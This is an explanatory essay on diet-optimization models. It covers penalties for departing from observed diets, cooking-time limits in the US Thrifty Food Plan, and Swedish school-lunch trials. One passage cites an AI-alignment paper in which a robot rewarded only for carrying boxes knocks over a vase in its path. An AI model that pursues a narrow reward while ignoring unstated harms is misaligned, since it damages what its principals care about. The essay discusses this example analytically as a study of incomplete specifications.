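Foytik and Locks wrote their own palatability rules, and Balintfy questioned diners about individual dishes. Most diet researchers now start from the *observed diet*, which is what existing surveys record a person or population as eating. They treat it as a sign of people's tastes and culture, and look for a plan that meets the nutritional requirements while changing that diet as little as possible.

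Diet models that stay close to what people already eat aim for *acceptability*, which is broader than palatability because whether people would adopt a diet depends on culture, familiarity and practicality as well as taste. Baungaard, Aceves-Martins and colleagues (2026), in *Application of acceptability in dietary optimisation models*, reviewed 49 studies from 2013 to 2025 that aimed for acceptable diets. Of these, 31 minimized change from the observed diet and 32 set limits on how much of each food a plan could contain, so at least 14 did both.

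### Three ways to count a change

A program that minimizes change needs a formula for it. If *o* is the amount of a food that people eat now and *x* is the amount in the plan, the common penalties are:

$$\text{absolute: } \sum_i |x_i - o_i| \qquad \text{relative: } \sum_i \frac{|x_i - o_i|}{o_i} \qquad \text{squared: } \sum_i (x_i - o_i)^2$$

The absolute penalty adds up changes in grams, and the relative penalty adds up percentage changes. Under the squared penalty, a change twice as large counts four times as much. Researchers often square the percentage changes instead of the grams.

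Suppose the man in the invented shop needs another 12 grams of protein a day and will get it from beans, which have 22 grams per 100, and lentils, which have 24. He now eats 100 grams of beans and 10 grams of lentils a day. The best plan depends on the penalty:

| Penalty | Extra beans | Extra lentils |
|---|---|---|
| Absolute | none | 50 g |
| Squared | 25 g | 27 g |
| Relative | 55 g | none |
| Squared relative | 54 g | 0.6 g |

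Lentils contain slightly more protein, so adding 50 grams of them is the smallest possible change in total weight. The squared penalty favors a mixture because the first gram of change in either food adds almost nothing to the penalty, and each further gram adds more. Writing *b* and *l* for the extra beans and lentils in units of 100 grams, the problem is to minimize *b*² + *l*² while 22*b* + 24*l* = 12. The solution is:

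$$b = \frac{12 \times 22}{22^2 + 24^2} = 0.249, \qquad l = \frac{12 \times 24}{22^2 + 24^2} = 0.272$$

The relative penalty favors beans because the man already eats ten times as many beans as lentils. Another 55 grams of beans is a 55 percent increase, while another 50 grams of lentils would be a 500 percent increase. Squaring the percentages brings a small amount of lentils back into the plan. Under that penalty, the change in each food is proportional to its protein content times the square of the amount he eats now. He eats a tenth as many lentils as beans, so the change in lentils is about a hundredth as large.

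The absolute and relative penalties both put the whole change into one food. An analyst can write either penalty as a linear program by giving each food separate variables for an increase and a decrease. The counting argument that limits the cheapest diet to a few foods then also limits how many foods change. If five requirements bind and the foods have no limits of their own, at most five foods change.

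Leonard and Kiely (2024), in *Can micronutrient requirements be met by diets from sustainable sources*, report that some researchers recommend squared penalties because they consider many small changes more realistic than a few large ones. That assumption could be wrong for some people. A cook may find it easier to make lentil soup twice a week than to adjust 30 foods by a few grams each.

### Limits from the range of intakes

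A penalty discourages large changes but doesn't forbid them. Many studies therefore add limits based on percentiles. The 90th percentile of bean intake, for example, is the amount that 90 percent of people don't exceed. The reasoning is that if a tenth of the population eats at least that much, the amount isn't outlandish.

Verly-Jr, Sichieri and colleagues (2019), in *Planning dietary improvements without additional costs for low-income individuals in Brazil*, used such limits to look for better diets that poor households could afford. They divided Brazil into 89 areas and planned a diet for each. No food could fall below the 10th percentile of intake for the region. The upper limit was the 70th percentile in a "rigorous" version, the 80th in a "moderate" one and the 90th in a "flexible" one. These percentiles were based on average intakes in different localities, which vary less than the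 intakes of individuals, so the limits were tighter than they sound.

No diet in any of the 89 areas could meet all the nutritional requirements within the limits. Calcium, fiber, zinc and several vitamins were among the most frequent obstacles. Verly-Jr and colleagues then allowed diets to fall short of the unreachable targets, with a penalty for the shortfall. The resulting diets had up to 46 percent more fiber and 42 percent more calcium than people were getting, with no increase in spending.

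A follow-up study, *Reaching culturally acceptable and adequate diets at the lowest cost increment* (Verly, Darmon and colleagues, 2020), required adequate nutrition and loosened the limits instead. It set somewhat lower nutrient targets and minimized cost. Each food could rise above its current average by at most *d* grams, up to the size of a typical portion, and could fall by the same factor. If people ate 30 grams of a food on average and *d* was 30, the plan could at most double that to 60 grams or halve it to 15. The researchers raised *d* one gram at a time until an adequate diet became possible, usually at between 15 and 40 grams.

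At that point the poorest households would have had to spend $2.59 per person per day instead of $1.84, an increase of 40 percent, while the richest would have paid only 1.5 percent more. Allowing the diets to differ more from what people already ate made them cheaper, and the extra cost for the poorest eventually fell to about 10 cents a day. A poor family could therefore get better nutrition for less extra money if it accepted more unfamiliar meals.

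### What familiarity costs

In *Are the lowest-cost healthful food plans culturally and socially acceptable?* (2010), Maillot, Darmon and Drewnowski measured this trade-off in more detail. They used 1997 retail prices and a 1999 survey of French adults that recorded 614 foods. Their program minimized cost under three levels of nutritional requirements and seven levels of conformity to French eating habits, with each level keeping the restrictions of the one before.

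The lowest level of conformity had no restrictions. The next three kept energy intake between the 5th and 95th percentiles of what people ate, first for each broad food group, then for each subgroup, then for each narrow family such as fresh fruit. The fifth level also capped each individual food at the 95th percentile among the people who ate it. The last two excluded foods eaten by fewer than 2.5 percent and then fewer than 5 percent of people, which removed more than 400 of the 614 foods.

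When the only requirements were for energy, protein, carbohydrate and fat, the cheapest plan for a woman was porridge, sugar and vegetable oil. Meeting all the recommended nutrient levels took 12 foods, including carrots, radishes, chicken livers and herring, and cost about €1.50 a day. Under the strictest limits on how far the plan could depart from French eating habits, it had 35 foods, among them salmon, yogurt, kiwi fruit, paella and three kinds of chocolate. That plan cost €3.20 a day, and the equivalent for a man cost €3.40.

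The Stigler gap for the woman was thus about €1.70 a day, more than the nutritious diet itself cost. Maillot and colleagues conclude that conforming to cultural norms costs at least as much as improving nutrition, and that people who praise cheap healthy diets of beans, carrots and organ meats are accepting a departure from those norms. Their results support this if a food's being rarely eaten shows that eating it departs from a norm. Excluding uncommon foods also removed some that a few people may love, and it reduced variety. The woman's plan had about 50 foods before the last two restrictions.

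The US Department of Agriculture's Thrifty Food Plan, which sets the level of federal food benefits, instead caps the cost and minimizes the change from what low-income Americans eat. Maillot and colleagues point out that the changes were still large, because the plan allowed some foods to rise to ten times their average consumption. In the version they examined, the basket for a family of four had 137 percent more vegetables than the reference families ate, and 83 percent less fats, oils and sweets.

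How closely a plan matches people's eating habits also depends on how finely the analyst groups foods. Parlesak, Tetens and colleagues (2016), in *Use of Linear Programming to Develop Cost-Minimized Nutritionally Adequate Health Promoting Food Baskets*, planned a day's food for a family of four in Copenhagen. Their "culturally acceptable" basket had to match the average Danish consumption of each of 13 food groups, which tripled the cost of a nutritious basket from about 27 to 81 kroner. One group combined vegetables and pulses, and the program filled the family's entire 712-gram quota for that group with kidney beans because they were cheap.

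Danes don't each eat 178 grams of kidney beans a day and no other vegetables. The researchers recognized that such short lists of foods were monotonous, so they made further baskets that limited each food's share of its group. This raised the number of foods in the acceptable basket from 33 to 70. The limits resemble Locks's separation ratings. The group totals came from people's eating habits, but an analyst still had to decide how varied the foods within each group should be.

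### What researchers mean by acceptable

Baungaard and colleagues found that the literature is vague about what these penalties and limits represent. Thirteen of the 49 studies described their diets as acceptable without defining the term, and few of the others defined it clearly. The most common definitions were based on cultural relevance or familiarity. Others were based on whether a diet was feasible, palatable or suited to a particular person.

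The methods varied just as widely. Some programs chose among ten food groups and others among as many as 1,950 foods. Some studies set limits at percentiles, while others let each food vary within a range of, say, 80 to 120 percent of its present amount. Baungaard and colleagues found no consensus on how wide the limits should be. The width can determine the result, as in Brazil, where the percentile limits made adequate nutrition impossible.

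Only a quarter of the studies assessed, even to some degree, what the acceptability terms had done to the diets. This is a surprising gap, because a researcher can test the effect by removing a penalty or limit and running the program again. Without such a test, a reader can't tell whether a familiar-looking diet owes anything to the acceptability terms or would have come out much the same anyway. (Even fewer studies checked whether the public would accept the results.)

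Using the observed diet gives the public somewhat more influence than rules written by dietitians, as intended, but in these studies that influence generally ended with the survey data. Experts then chose the penalty and the width of the limits, usually by adapting earlier models or using their own judgment. In *A Review of the Use of Linear Programming to Optimize Diets*, van Dooren (2018) recommended acceptability constraints but noted that nobody had settled how to calculate acceptability. The newer review, published eight years later, suggests that this is still true.

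### Habit as evidence of preference

Income is the most obvious reason people might not eat what they prefer. A poor family that rarely buys fish may love it. An analyst who plans that family's food by staying close to its current diet will treat poverty as a preference for cheap food. Verly-Jr and colleagues partly avoided this by drawing their limits from households at all incomes in the same region. They assumed that poor people would eat as much of the more expensive foods as their richer neighbors do, if they could afford them. This is more generous than assuming that poor people like what they can afford, although it ignores any difference in taste between the two groups.

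Supply has a similar effect, since people can't eat what shops don't sell. Surveys also go out of date. Baungaard and colleagues found an average gap of eight years between collecting the dietary data and publishing the study. Leonard and Kiely note that older surveys often lack the plant-based substitutes for meat and dairy that are now common, so a program that uses those surveys can't recommend the substitutes, even if many people now buy them.

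Even new records can be wrong. Maillot and colleagues discarded the food diaries of 596 of the 1,985 people in the French survey because their reported energy intakes were implausible. If someone leaves snacks out of a food diary, the program will start from an inaccurate diet and minimize departures from it.

An average diet also differs from what most people eat. In *Nutritionally adequate, healthy, and climate-friendly diets following the Nordic Nutrition Recommendations 2023*, Lengle, Zhang and colleagues (2025) planned diets for Norway, where adults averaged about 165 grams of meat a day. The quarter of the sample who ate the least meat averaged 45 grams, and the quarter who ate the most averaged 309 grams. A plan that starts from 165 grams therefore starts with nearly four times as much meat as the lowest quarter eats and about half as much as the highest quarter eats.

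One response is to start from the habits of a smaller group. *Hispanic Thrifty Food Plan (H-TFP)* (Poinsot, Maillot and Drewnowski, 2024) bases a version of the US plan on the diets of Hispanic participants in a national survey and keeps the cost at the official $186 a week for a family of four. But "Hispanic" still covers many cuisines.

When the data exist, the person's own diet is a better starting point. Van Dooren reports that by 1992 Soden and Fletcher at the University of Salford had a program that found the smallest changes to one person's diet needed to meet the nutritional targets. Some leading British hospitals used it. Yet only eight of the 49 studies in the 2026 review planned diets for individuals. One reason is that governments want a single set of guidelines, and thousands of personal diets are hard to summarize.

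Planning for individuals can also affect how much each person has to change their diet. Leonard and Kiely describe two French studies of diets that cut greenhouse gas emissions from food by 30 percent. One required every person to make that cut, while the other required it only of the population as a whole, so people with high-emission diets changed more. The group with the largest reductions ate 55 grams less beef, lamb and similar meat a day, and the group with the lowest emissions ate 9 grams less.

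### One gram of legumes

The most serious objection to penalizing change is that people sometimes want to change their habits, or have good reason to. An unusually clear example comes from *Exploring healthy and climate-friendly diets for Danish adults* (2023), in which Nordman, Lassen and colleagues looked for a diet that met nutritional and health targets and produced 31 percent less greenhouse gas than the average Danish diet. Denmark's official "plant-rich" diet already achieved this, but it required large changes, such as raising legume consumption from about 1 gram a day to 40.

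Nordman and colleagues penalized squared relative changes in the diet, and their optimized diet still contained only 1 gram of legumes. They attribute this to their modeling approach and say it doesn't show that legumes have no place in a sustainable diet. If legumes are one food group, raising them from 1 gram to 40 is a 3,900 percent increase, which adds 39 squared, or 1,521, to the penalty, while doubling any food group adds only 1.

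The penalty is also lopsided, because a food can rise by thousands of percent but can't fall by more than 100 percent. Removing a popular food therefore adds little to the penalty. Cutting a food group by 90 percent adds 0.81, which is less than going from 1 gram of legumes to 2 adds. The Danish plan accordingly kept legumes where they were and cut beef and lamb, soft drinks and alcoholic drinks by 90 percent each, as far as its limits allowed, though many Danes would probably rather eat some legumes than give up nearly all their alcoholic drinks.

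To compare the two diets, Nordman and colleagues averaged each one's percentage changes from the present diet over 50 food groups. The average was 38 percent for the optimized diet and 169 percent for the official diet. The optimized diet's low score was to be expected, because the program had minimized nearly the same quantity, so it is not strong evidence that this diet would be more acceptable. On the rounded figures, legumes alone account for almost half of the official diet's 169 percent. The researchers acknowledge that the two diets might appeal to different people.

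Lengle and colleagues used the same penalty in Norway, with similar results. Legumes rose only from 4 grams a day to 6 when the program had to meet the nutritional and health guidelines. Cakes and cookies rose from 41 grams to 71, an increase few nutritionists would have intended. Early plans contained up to 14 eggs a week, so the researchers capped eggs at about one a day, and every diet in their main results contained the maximum.

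They also ran a version that required at least 40 grams of legumes, which is the remedy Leonard and Kiely suggest when people eat little of a desirable food. Emissions could then fall by 35 percent, compared with 30 percent in the original version, and the plan with the lowest emissions had 72 grams of legumes. Adding a requirement can't by itself make a larger reduction possible, so the researchers had probably also lifted the cap that kept each food below the 95th percentile of present intake. If so, the cap had prevented a useful change only because few Norwegians had made it yet.

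In another version, Lengle and colleagues required the plan to keep all 62 grams a day of beef, lamb and other ruminant meat, which matters to Norwegian culture. Emissions could then fall by at most 15 percent. That cut required an average departure of 120 percent from the present diet, compared with 81 percent for the original version's 30 percent cut. Keeping the ruminant meat meant giving up much more of everything else, including nearly all pork and poultry. The departure score doesn't show whether Norwegians would accept that exchange, because it weights lamb the same as any other food group.

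### Why familiar diets are still a good first guess

These objections show that the observed diet is a poor measure of what people would like best, but it is better evidence of what they can tolerate. People can buy, cook and digest it, and their families put up with it, so it satisfies many unwritten conditions well enough for them to keep eating it. A plan close to it will probably satisfy most of those conditions too, whereas a plan far from it might break any of them.

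A rule that kept the amount of each food within the range people normally eat would have blocked all of Dantzig's absurd menus, even if nobody had found the separate mistakes behind them. It is also easier to apply than Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's remedy of holding every unmentioned attribute constant, because it requires only a survey of what people eat rather than a complete list of what they care about, which may be impossible to make.

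Some researchers take the idea further by building plans from whole diets instead of separate foods. The program can only blend diets that real people recorded, so foods that people eat together tend to stay together. Nordman and colleagues consider this approach promising but point out that the blend can't be better than the best diet anyone in the survey already eats.

So when an analyst knows nothing else about a person, staying close to a familiar diet is the safest choice. It becomes a worse choice as the analyst learns more, particularly about the foods the person is willing to change. One of the studies in the 2026 review asked people to rate from 1 to 10 how willing they were to change their meat consumption. Nordman and colleagues similarly suggest giving each food its own weight in the penalty:

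$$\sum_i w_i \left(\frac{x_i - o_i}{o_i}\right)^2$$

A low weight *w* means the person wouldn't mind a change in that food. In the shop, the squared relative penalty gave the man 54 grams of extra beans and almost no extra lentils. If he says he would gladly eat more lentils, the analyst can reduce *w* for lentils to a hundredth of its value for beans. The best plan then has 25 grams of extra beans and 27 grams of extra lentils.

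## Time, skill and safety: limits nobody states

A penalty weight can express how willing someone is to eat more lentils, but not whether they have a stove. Someone without a stove can't use dried lentils, however much they like them.

A person will give up an omitted preference if satisfying it costs too much. The man in the invented shop values 100 grams of chicken at 65 cents, so he will go without it if it costs 80. But he would not eat a dangerous amount of salt, however much it saved him on groceries. That limit is an unstated constraint, which people would break only for a very large sum, if at all.

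If an analyst enters a safety limit as a penalty in the objective, the program will break the limit whenever the savings exceed the penalty. If the analyst enters a mild preference as a constraint, the program will satisfy it at any cost, and the man could pay $5 for a serving of chicken he values at 65 cents.

Whether a limit is absolute also depends on how long people have to adjust. Someone without an oven cannot bake dinner tonight, but within a year they could buy one for a few hundred dollars.

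### Is an hour a price or a limit?

Cooking time can work either way. *Modernizing SNAP Benefits* (Ziliak, 2016) builds on the economist Gary Becker's argument that the full price of a meal includes the time people spend shopping, cooking and cleaning up. Suppose a family makes seven dinners a week. A dinner from scratch costs $4 and takes 90 minutes, while a prepared one costs $9 and takes 15 minutes.

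| Dinners from scratch | Prepared dinners | Cost | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 0 | $28 | 10.5 hours |
| 4 | 3 | $43 | 6.75 hours |
| 3 | 4 | $48 | 5.5 hours |
| 0 | 7 | $63 | 1.75 hours |

Each switch to a prepared dinner costs $5 and saves an hour and a quarter, so the family can in effect buy free time at $4 an hour. If the family has plenty of money, time is a preference like any other, and it will buy prepared dinners if it values an hour at more than $4 and cook otherwise.

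Now suppose the family has $43 and 5.5 hours. On that budget it must cook at least four dinners from scratch, but it has time for only three, so no plan works. Another $5 or another hour and a quarter would be enough. Time is a limit for this family because it can't afford to buy quicker dinners. With less than an hour and three-quarters, no plan would work even for a rich family.

A program that ignores time recommends that a family cook seven dinners from scratch for $28. If a government set the family's food allowance at that amount, the family would have to cook for 10.5 hours a week to live on it.

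### The Thrifty Food Plan

The US Department of Agriculture (USDA) has faced this criticism over its Thrifty Food Plan. The plan's cost sets the maximum benefit in the Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program (SNAP), formerly food stamps, which served one in seven Americans in 2015. The calculation uses a reference family of a man, a woman and two children under 12, and the government scales the result for households of other sizes. It expects households to spend 30 percent of their net income on food:

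$$\text{benefit} = \text{maximum} - 0.3 \times \text{net income}$$

In 2016 the maximum for a family of four was $649 a month, so a family with $1,000 of net income received $349.

Ziliak describes the 2006 version of the model, which USDA solved separately for 15 groups of people by age and sex. It chose amounts of 58 kinds of food, staying as close as possible to what low-income people ate. Writing *D* for the distance between the plan *x* and the observed diet *o*, the problem was:

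$$\text{minimize } D(x, o) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \text{nutrition and food-group targets}, \quad \sum_i c_i x_i \le B$$

The budget *B* was the cost of the previous plan, adjusted for inflation. USDA had kept it constant in real terms since introducing the plan in 1975, so the official cost of a thrifty diet was an input to the model rather than a result.

The model had no limit on cooking time. If *τ* is the time it takes to prepare a unit of each food and *T* is the time a household has, the missing constraint is:

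$$\sum_i \tau_i x_i \le T$$

Time didn't appear in the objective either. Ziliak argues that the model therefore met its nutrition targets within a fixed budget by replacing prepared foods with cheap ingredients and unpaid work.

Keeping the recommended diet close to the observed one might have prevented this, since people have time for the food they already eat. But the diet records included restaurant food, which diners don't have to cook, whereas SNAP pays for food to prepare at home. If a person often ate beans at a restaurant, those beans counted as part of their observed diet.

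### Thirteen hours or four

In 2000, USDA published two weeks of recipes based on the 1999 plan, with preparation times. According to Ziliak, Rose added up these times in *Food stamps, the thrifty food plan, and meal preparation* (2007) and got 16.1 hours a week for the family of four, not counting shopping or cleaning up. Davis and You (2011), in *Not enough money or not enough time*, put the figure at 13.1 hours. The women in their sample, who headed households alone, spent an average of 4.4 hours.

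The gap is probably much smaller for couples. The USDA Economic Research Service's *Shopping for, preparing, and eating food* reports that adults in SNAP spent 47 minutes a day cooking, serving and cleaning up in 2006 and 2007. Two such adults would spend about 11 hours a week between them, which is still less than the recipes require.

Davis and You also converted the hours into money, valuing each at $10.48, the average wage of a private household cook. When they ignored time, 62 percent of single-headed households spent enough to reach the plan's target, and the average household spent 35 percent more than it needed to. When they counted time, only 13 percent reached the target, and the average household fell 40 percent short. They conclude that these households lack time more than money.

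Pricing every hour at $10.48 assumes households can always buy and sell time, and there is some evidence that they do trade it for money. SNAP participants spent 57 percent more time on meals than people with higher incomes. But women in the program who had jobs spent 36 percent less time preparing food than those who didn't. The USDA Economic Research Service (2007) also found that working full time and being a single parent seemed to affect cooking time more than earnings or household income did. We would expect this if many people cook less because they don't have enough time, regardless of what an hour is worth to them.

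Ziliak proposed raising the maximum benefit by 20 percent to cover time, which would have brought it to $779 a month in 2016. The 20 percent figure is near the bottom of Davis and You's range of 17 to 55 percent. Ziliak chose a low figure partly because the 2006 plan contained more convenience foods than the 1999 plan and so presumably took less time. Cutting the time requirement from 16 hours to eight would lower the necessary increase to 10 percent.

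A uniform increase is easy to administer, but it treats households alike even when they have very different amounts of time. In the dinner example, a 20 percent increase would raise the family's $43 to $51.60, which is enough for the plan with three dinners from scratch. A family with only three hours a week would need $58, so it still couldn't afford a workable plan. A retired couple who enjoy cooking might not need the extra money.

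### A higher budget, then a fixed one

In 2021, USDA reevaluated the Thrifty Food Plan without holding its cost constant, and the cost rose by about 21 percent, to $27.60 a day for the reference family. USDA also changed the observed diet used in the model's objective. According to *Variations on the Thrifty Food Plan* (Zhao, Fan and colleagues, 2025), the 2021 model stays as close as possible to the average diet of Americans who eat healthily, rather than that of people with low incomes.

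The increase was close to the one Ziliak had proposed, but it wasn't calculated from cooking time. Bardin, Kranker and colleagues (2026), in *A Feasibility Assessment of Alternative Approaches for Reevaluating the Thrifty Food Plan*, list dietary needs, consumption patterns and food prices as the kinds of constraint in the 2021 model. Families could still spend the extra money on foods that save time, such as canned beans instead of dried.

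The One Big Beautiful Bill Act (U.S. Congress, 2025) fixed the budget again. USDA had expected to reevaluate the plan in 2026, but the law doesn't allow this before October 1, 2027, and a reevaluation cannot raise the cost. Until then, the cost follows the Consumer Price Index for urban consumers, whereas it used to follow the prices of the foods in the plan. If food prices rise faster than other prices, the benefit will buy less of the plan each year.

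Bardin and colleagues were already testing other ways to construct the plan for USDA when the law passed. A panel of experts had preferred to use the purchases of real families who ate healthily, because such families would already have accounted for practicality and taste. But Bardin and colleagues found too few of these families in the available data to estimate the cost reliably.

They also had nutritionists write healthy, lower-cost menus. These cost an average of $44.73 a day, about 60 percent more than the model's plan, and none cost as little as the law now requires. The whole difference can't be attributed to practicality, because the nutritionists didn't have a price for every ingredient as they worked. But people who plan actual meals evidently make many choices that the model doesn't, much as the dietitians of the 1930s did.

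### Skills, shops and poisonous beans

A cheap diet also works only if someone knows how to cook it. Ziliak cites a 2013 Institute of Medicine panel, which found the Thrifty Food Plan's assumptions unrealistic partly because many participants lacked the skills to cook from scratch.

An analyst can account for cooking skill in the program by removing the foods that require it. In a 2013 study of low-cost diets for New Zealand, Wilson and colleagues used a food-skills constraint that excluded flour, lentils and dried peas. These are among the cheapest sources of energy and protein in most shops, so excluding them can make the diet more expensive.

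In the invented shop, such a rule can more than triple the man's food bill. Suppose he can neither bake nor cook dried beans, and the shop also sells bread at $0.30 per 100 grams, with 250 kilocalories and 10 grams of protein in each 100 grams. His cheapest plan is now 960 grams of bread a day, which costs $2.88 instead of $0.865. Learning to cook would save him about $2 a day. His lack of skill is a limit this week, but over a year it is a preference if he has the time to learn.

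People also can't buy what their shops don't sell. Ziliak reports that researchers looked for 107 items from the Thrifty Food Plan in stores in Boston and Philadelphia. They couldn't find 16 percent of the items in Boston or 38 percent in Philadelphia. A national average price doesn't show whether local stores carry an item.

Safety can also depend on the cook's skill. Parlesak and colleagues' basket for a Copenhagen family gave each person 178 grams of kidney beans a day. Undercooked red kidney beans contain a toxin that causes severe vomiting. Boiling destroys it, but a slow cooker may not get hot enough. A program given only prices and nutrients would recommend the same beans whether or not the family knew how to cook them safely.

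### Why nobody mentions them

People leave out limits like these mainly because they expect others to share them. A customer who asks for a cheap dinner doesn't add that it should be safe to eat, because any cook would assume that.

People also never reach many of these limits in ordinary life. Dantzig's doctor could omit a limit on salt because brine tastes so bad that people stop drinking it long before it endangers them. Preferences often protect people from exceeding limits they have never thought about. Dantzig's program didn't account for taste, so it recommended more salt than anyone would willingly consume. Omitting a preference can therefore make a recommended diet dangerous as well as unpleasant.

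Relaxing a limit that never binds changes nothing, so people have no occasion to notice it until a strange plan breaks it.

A limit on cooking time would have mattered more with each decade, but the people writing the model felt that limit less than the people cooking the meals. Ziliak reports that even in the 1960s, women spent less time on meals than the 13 to 16 hours that the 1999 plan would require. By 1995 they spent five to eight hours less. More women had taken paid jobs, and prepared food had improved. From 1996, welfare reform also required many SNAP recipients to work.

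### What contracts leave out

Economists and lawyers study the same difficulty in contracts. An *incomplete contract* doesn't specify what the parties should do in every possible situation. Nearly all contracts are incomplete because people can't foresee everything, writing more terms costs money, and a court couldn't verify whether some terms had been met.

Contracts still work because law and custom supply many of the missing terms. Someone who buys a can of beans from an American grocer doesn't need to negotiate a promise that the beans are fit to eat, because the law normally implies one. Where no specific rule applies, a court can consider what is usual in the trade or what the parties would reasonably have expected.

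Dylan Hadfield-Menell and the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield apply this to AI in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2019). In one example, a robot earns a reward for carrying boxes across a room. If someone puts a vase in its path, the robot knocks the vase over, because the reward covers only boxes. A worker with an equally brief contract would walk around the vase, knowing that the employer would object to breaking it and that others would side with the employer. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield conclude that researchers should try to build AI systems that fill gaps as people do, by drawing on the norms and institutions around a contract.

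This seems right for the limits that everybody shares. A diet program that accounted well for custom would never have suggested 200 bouillon cubes. But custom can't reveal that a particular man has no oven or that a particular mother has four hours a week to cook. It can also be out of date. The assumption that somebody in a poor household has two hours a day to cook was a kind of custom, and it stayed in the Thrifty Food Plan after most households had stopped living that way. Courts have an advantage here because they fill a gap after a dispute has drawn attention to it and can hear from both parties.

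### When the limits leave no plan

Every household lacks something, whether time, skill, equipment, storage or local shops. An analyst who adds a constraint for each may eventually rule out every adequate diet, as the percentile limits did in Brazil.

Somebody then has to decide which constraint to relax, and that decision can be hard to see in a technical model. *Thrifty Food Plan*, the US Government Accountability Office's review of the 2021 reevaluation, gives an example of manual adjustments to the model's constraints. A time limit would need the same kind of judgment. Setting *T* at 13 hours a week means expecting poor families to cook for nearly two hours a day. Lowering it to four hours means spending more public money or accepting a worse diet.

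But leaving *T* out is still a judgment about time, because a program with no time limit gives the same answer as one that assumes unlimited hours, the most demanding assumption possible. If the household doesn't have enough time to follow the plan, it has to skip meals, eat worse or go without sleep.

Finding that no plan works can also be useful. In the dinner example, it shows that the family is short by $5 or by an hour and a quarter, and officials can decide openly whether to provide either. An analyst can check the finished plan and add the limits it breaks, rather than include every conceivable one. A shortage of freezer space, for example, doesn't matter to someone whose plan is flour and dried beans. This works only for limits somebody thinks to check, so the people who will cook the food should do some of the checking.

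Under the 2025 law, USDA couldn't raise the budget if it added a realistic time limit and found that no plan could meet it within the fixed budget. It would have to lower the nutritional targets, relax its other limits on the foods in the plan, or remove the time limit.

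## Whether people eat the optimized diets

An analyst who keeps a diet plan close to familiar food is predicting that people will eat it. Diet researchers have seldom tested this prediction by measuring *acceptance*, which is what people do when they are served the food.

Of the 49 studies that Baungaard and colleagues reviewed, only three assessed how acceptable their finished diets were. Those three calculated scores, such as an index of similarity between diets, or compared their results with trends like eating less meat. A similarity score assumes that people accept diets that resemble their own, so it can't test whether they do. *Improving school lunch menus with multi-objective optimisation* describes American menus that serve less beef and cheese and more fish and legumes, with up to 71 percent less environmental impact. It recommends that future studies find out whether students accept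 them.

The best evidence comes from three trials of OPTIMAT, a Swedish method for planning school lunches.

### Lunch in 13 Swedish schools

Swedish schools give all pupils aged 6 to 16 a free hot lunch. Eustachio Colombo, Patterson and colleagues (2020), in *Sustainable and acceptable school meals through optimization analysis*, started from a four-week menu that a municipality near Stockholm already used, with 40 dishes made from 147 foods. Their program minimized the sum of the percentage changes in these foods. The new menu had to meet the nutritional guidelines for school lunches and cut greenhouse gas emissions by 40 percent. The amount of each food could fall by at most 75 percent or rise to at most double, so the program couldn't remove any food or add a new one. The resulting menu had 32 percent less meat, and its ingredients cost 11 percent less.

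This solution was only a shopping list, so a professional meal planner turned it into dishes that resembled the old ones. Three schools served the old menu for four weeks and, after a break, the new one for four weeks. Each day the kitchen staff weighed the food they prepared, the leftovers and the food that pupils threw away.

*Successful Implementation of Climate-Friendly, Nutritious, and Acceptable School Meals in Practice* (Schäfer Elinder, Eustachio Colombo and colleagues, 2020) repeated the trial in four schools in Uppsala with a smaller cut in emissions. Because of the pandemic, it compared only three weeks of each menu. *Acceptance of Low-Carbon School Meals with and without Information* (André, Eustachio Colombo and colleagues, 2023) then tested a 20 percent cut in Lund, with seven weeks of each menu. Two of the six schools kept the old menu as a control group, and two of the other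 four showed pupils a video about the change.

| Trial | Emissions | Ingredient cost | Plate waste per pupil, before and after (grams) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near Stockholm, three schools | −40% | −7 to −14% | 23 to 24; 32 to 35; 39 to 32 |
| Uppsala, four schools | −28% | −3% | 16 to 21; 25 to 24; 26 to 44; 26 to 32 |
| Lund, new menu | −20% | almost unchanged | 22 to 24 |
| Lund, new menu and video | −20% | almost unchanged | 18 to 22 |
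| Lund, control group | old menu | old menu | 25 to 24 |

Few of the changes in eating or waste were statistically significant, so all three teams concluded that pupils accepted the new menus. But each trial had only a few schools, and waste varied widely with the day's dishes, so a trial could easily have missed a moderate change. In one school near Stockholm, the average pupil ate 286 grams of lunch before the change and 201 grams after it, a drop of 30 percent. Even this drop was not statistically significant in the researchers' model, which allowed for trends within each period.

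Some changes were significant. In Uppsala, plate waste rose in one school and began to rise in another, where staff said that pupils with intellectual disabilities were more averse to new food. In Lund, pupils who had the new menu and the video took 18 grams less food than before, while the control group took 25 grams more, a difference that wasn't quite significant. André and colleagues couldn't explain the control group's increase, and they acknowledge that a larger sample might have revealed real differences between the groups.

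No team randomly assigned schools to menus. In *Beyond the menu*, Xing and Wu (2026) reviewed research on sustainable school food and rated the support for changing menus as limited.

The trials rule out widespread rejection of the new lunches, and near Stockholm the number of pupils eating lunch didn't fall. But average plate waste rose in five of the seven schools in the first two trials, usually by a few grams, and in both Lund groups with the new menu, so a small loss of acceptance is still quite possible.

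### Satisfied with what?

Near Stockholm, 36 percent of the pupils surveyed rated their school lunch good or very good before the menu changed, and 34 percent did afterward. Under both menus, more than 70 percent said the food rarely or never tasted good, so satisfaction had little room to fall. Schäfer Elinder and colleagues recognize that a program that stays close to an unpopular menu will probably produce another one.

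Eustachio Colombo, Schäfer Elinder and colleagues (2021), in *Barriers and facilitators to successful implementation of sustainable school meals*, interviewed 29 pupils and 13 kitchen workers after the first trial. Some pupils hadn't noticed the new menu, and pupils generally said most of the food tasted better. The kitchen staff remembered more complaints and thought pupils had eaten less. The researchers suggest that the staff were paying more attention to complaints during the trial. That may be so, but the weights from one of the three schools also indicate that pupils ate less.

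The staff also said that several of the new dishes took much longer to prepare, and that leftover bean dishes didn't reheat well. The program had counted the price of ingredients but not the cooks' time, the same omission as in the Thrifty Food Plan. Part of the 11 percent saving may therefore have come from extra work in the kitchen.

### The people who edited the menus

The pupils near Stockholm never ate exactly the diet the program produced. The program had doubled the amount of potatoes, and the meal planner cut that amount by 29 percent. The planner also added rye bread and tortillas, which weren't on the old menu. The school chefs then swapped one kind of bean for another, left beans out of a few dishes and twice replaced a main dish.

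These edits made the menu less acceptable by the program's measure, the average change per food. That average rose from 15.2 percent in the program's solution to 16.2 percent in the planner's menu, and to between 16.4 and 19.7 percent in the meals the schools served. But the planner and chefs made many of the edits because they expected pupils to like the results better. If they were right, the measure left out something they knew about what makes meals acceptable.

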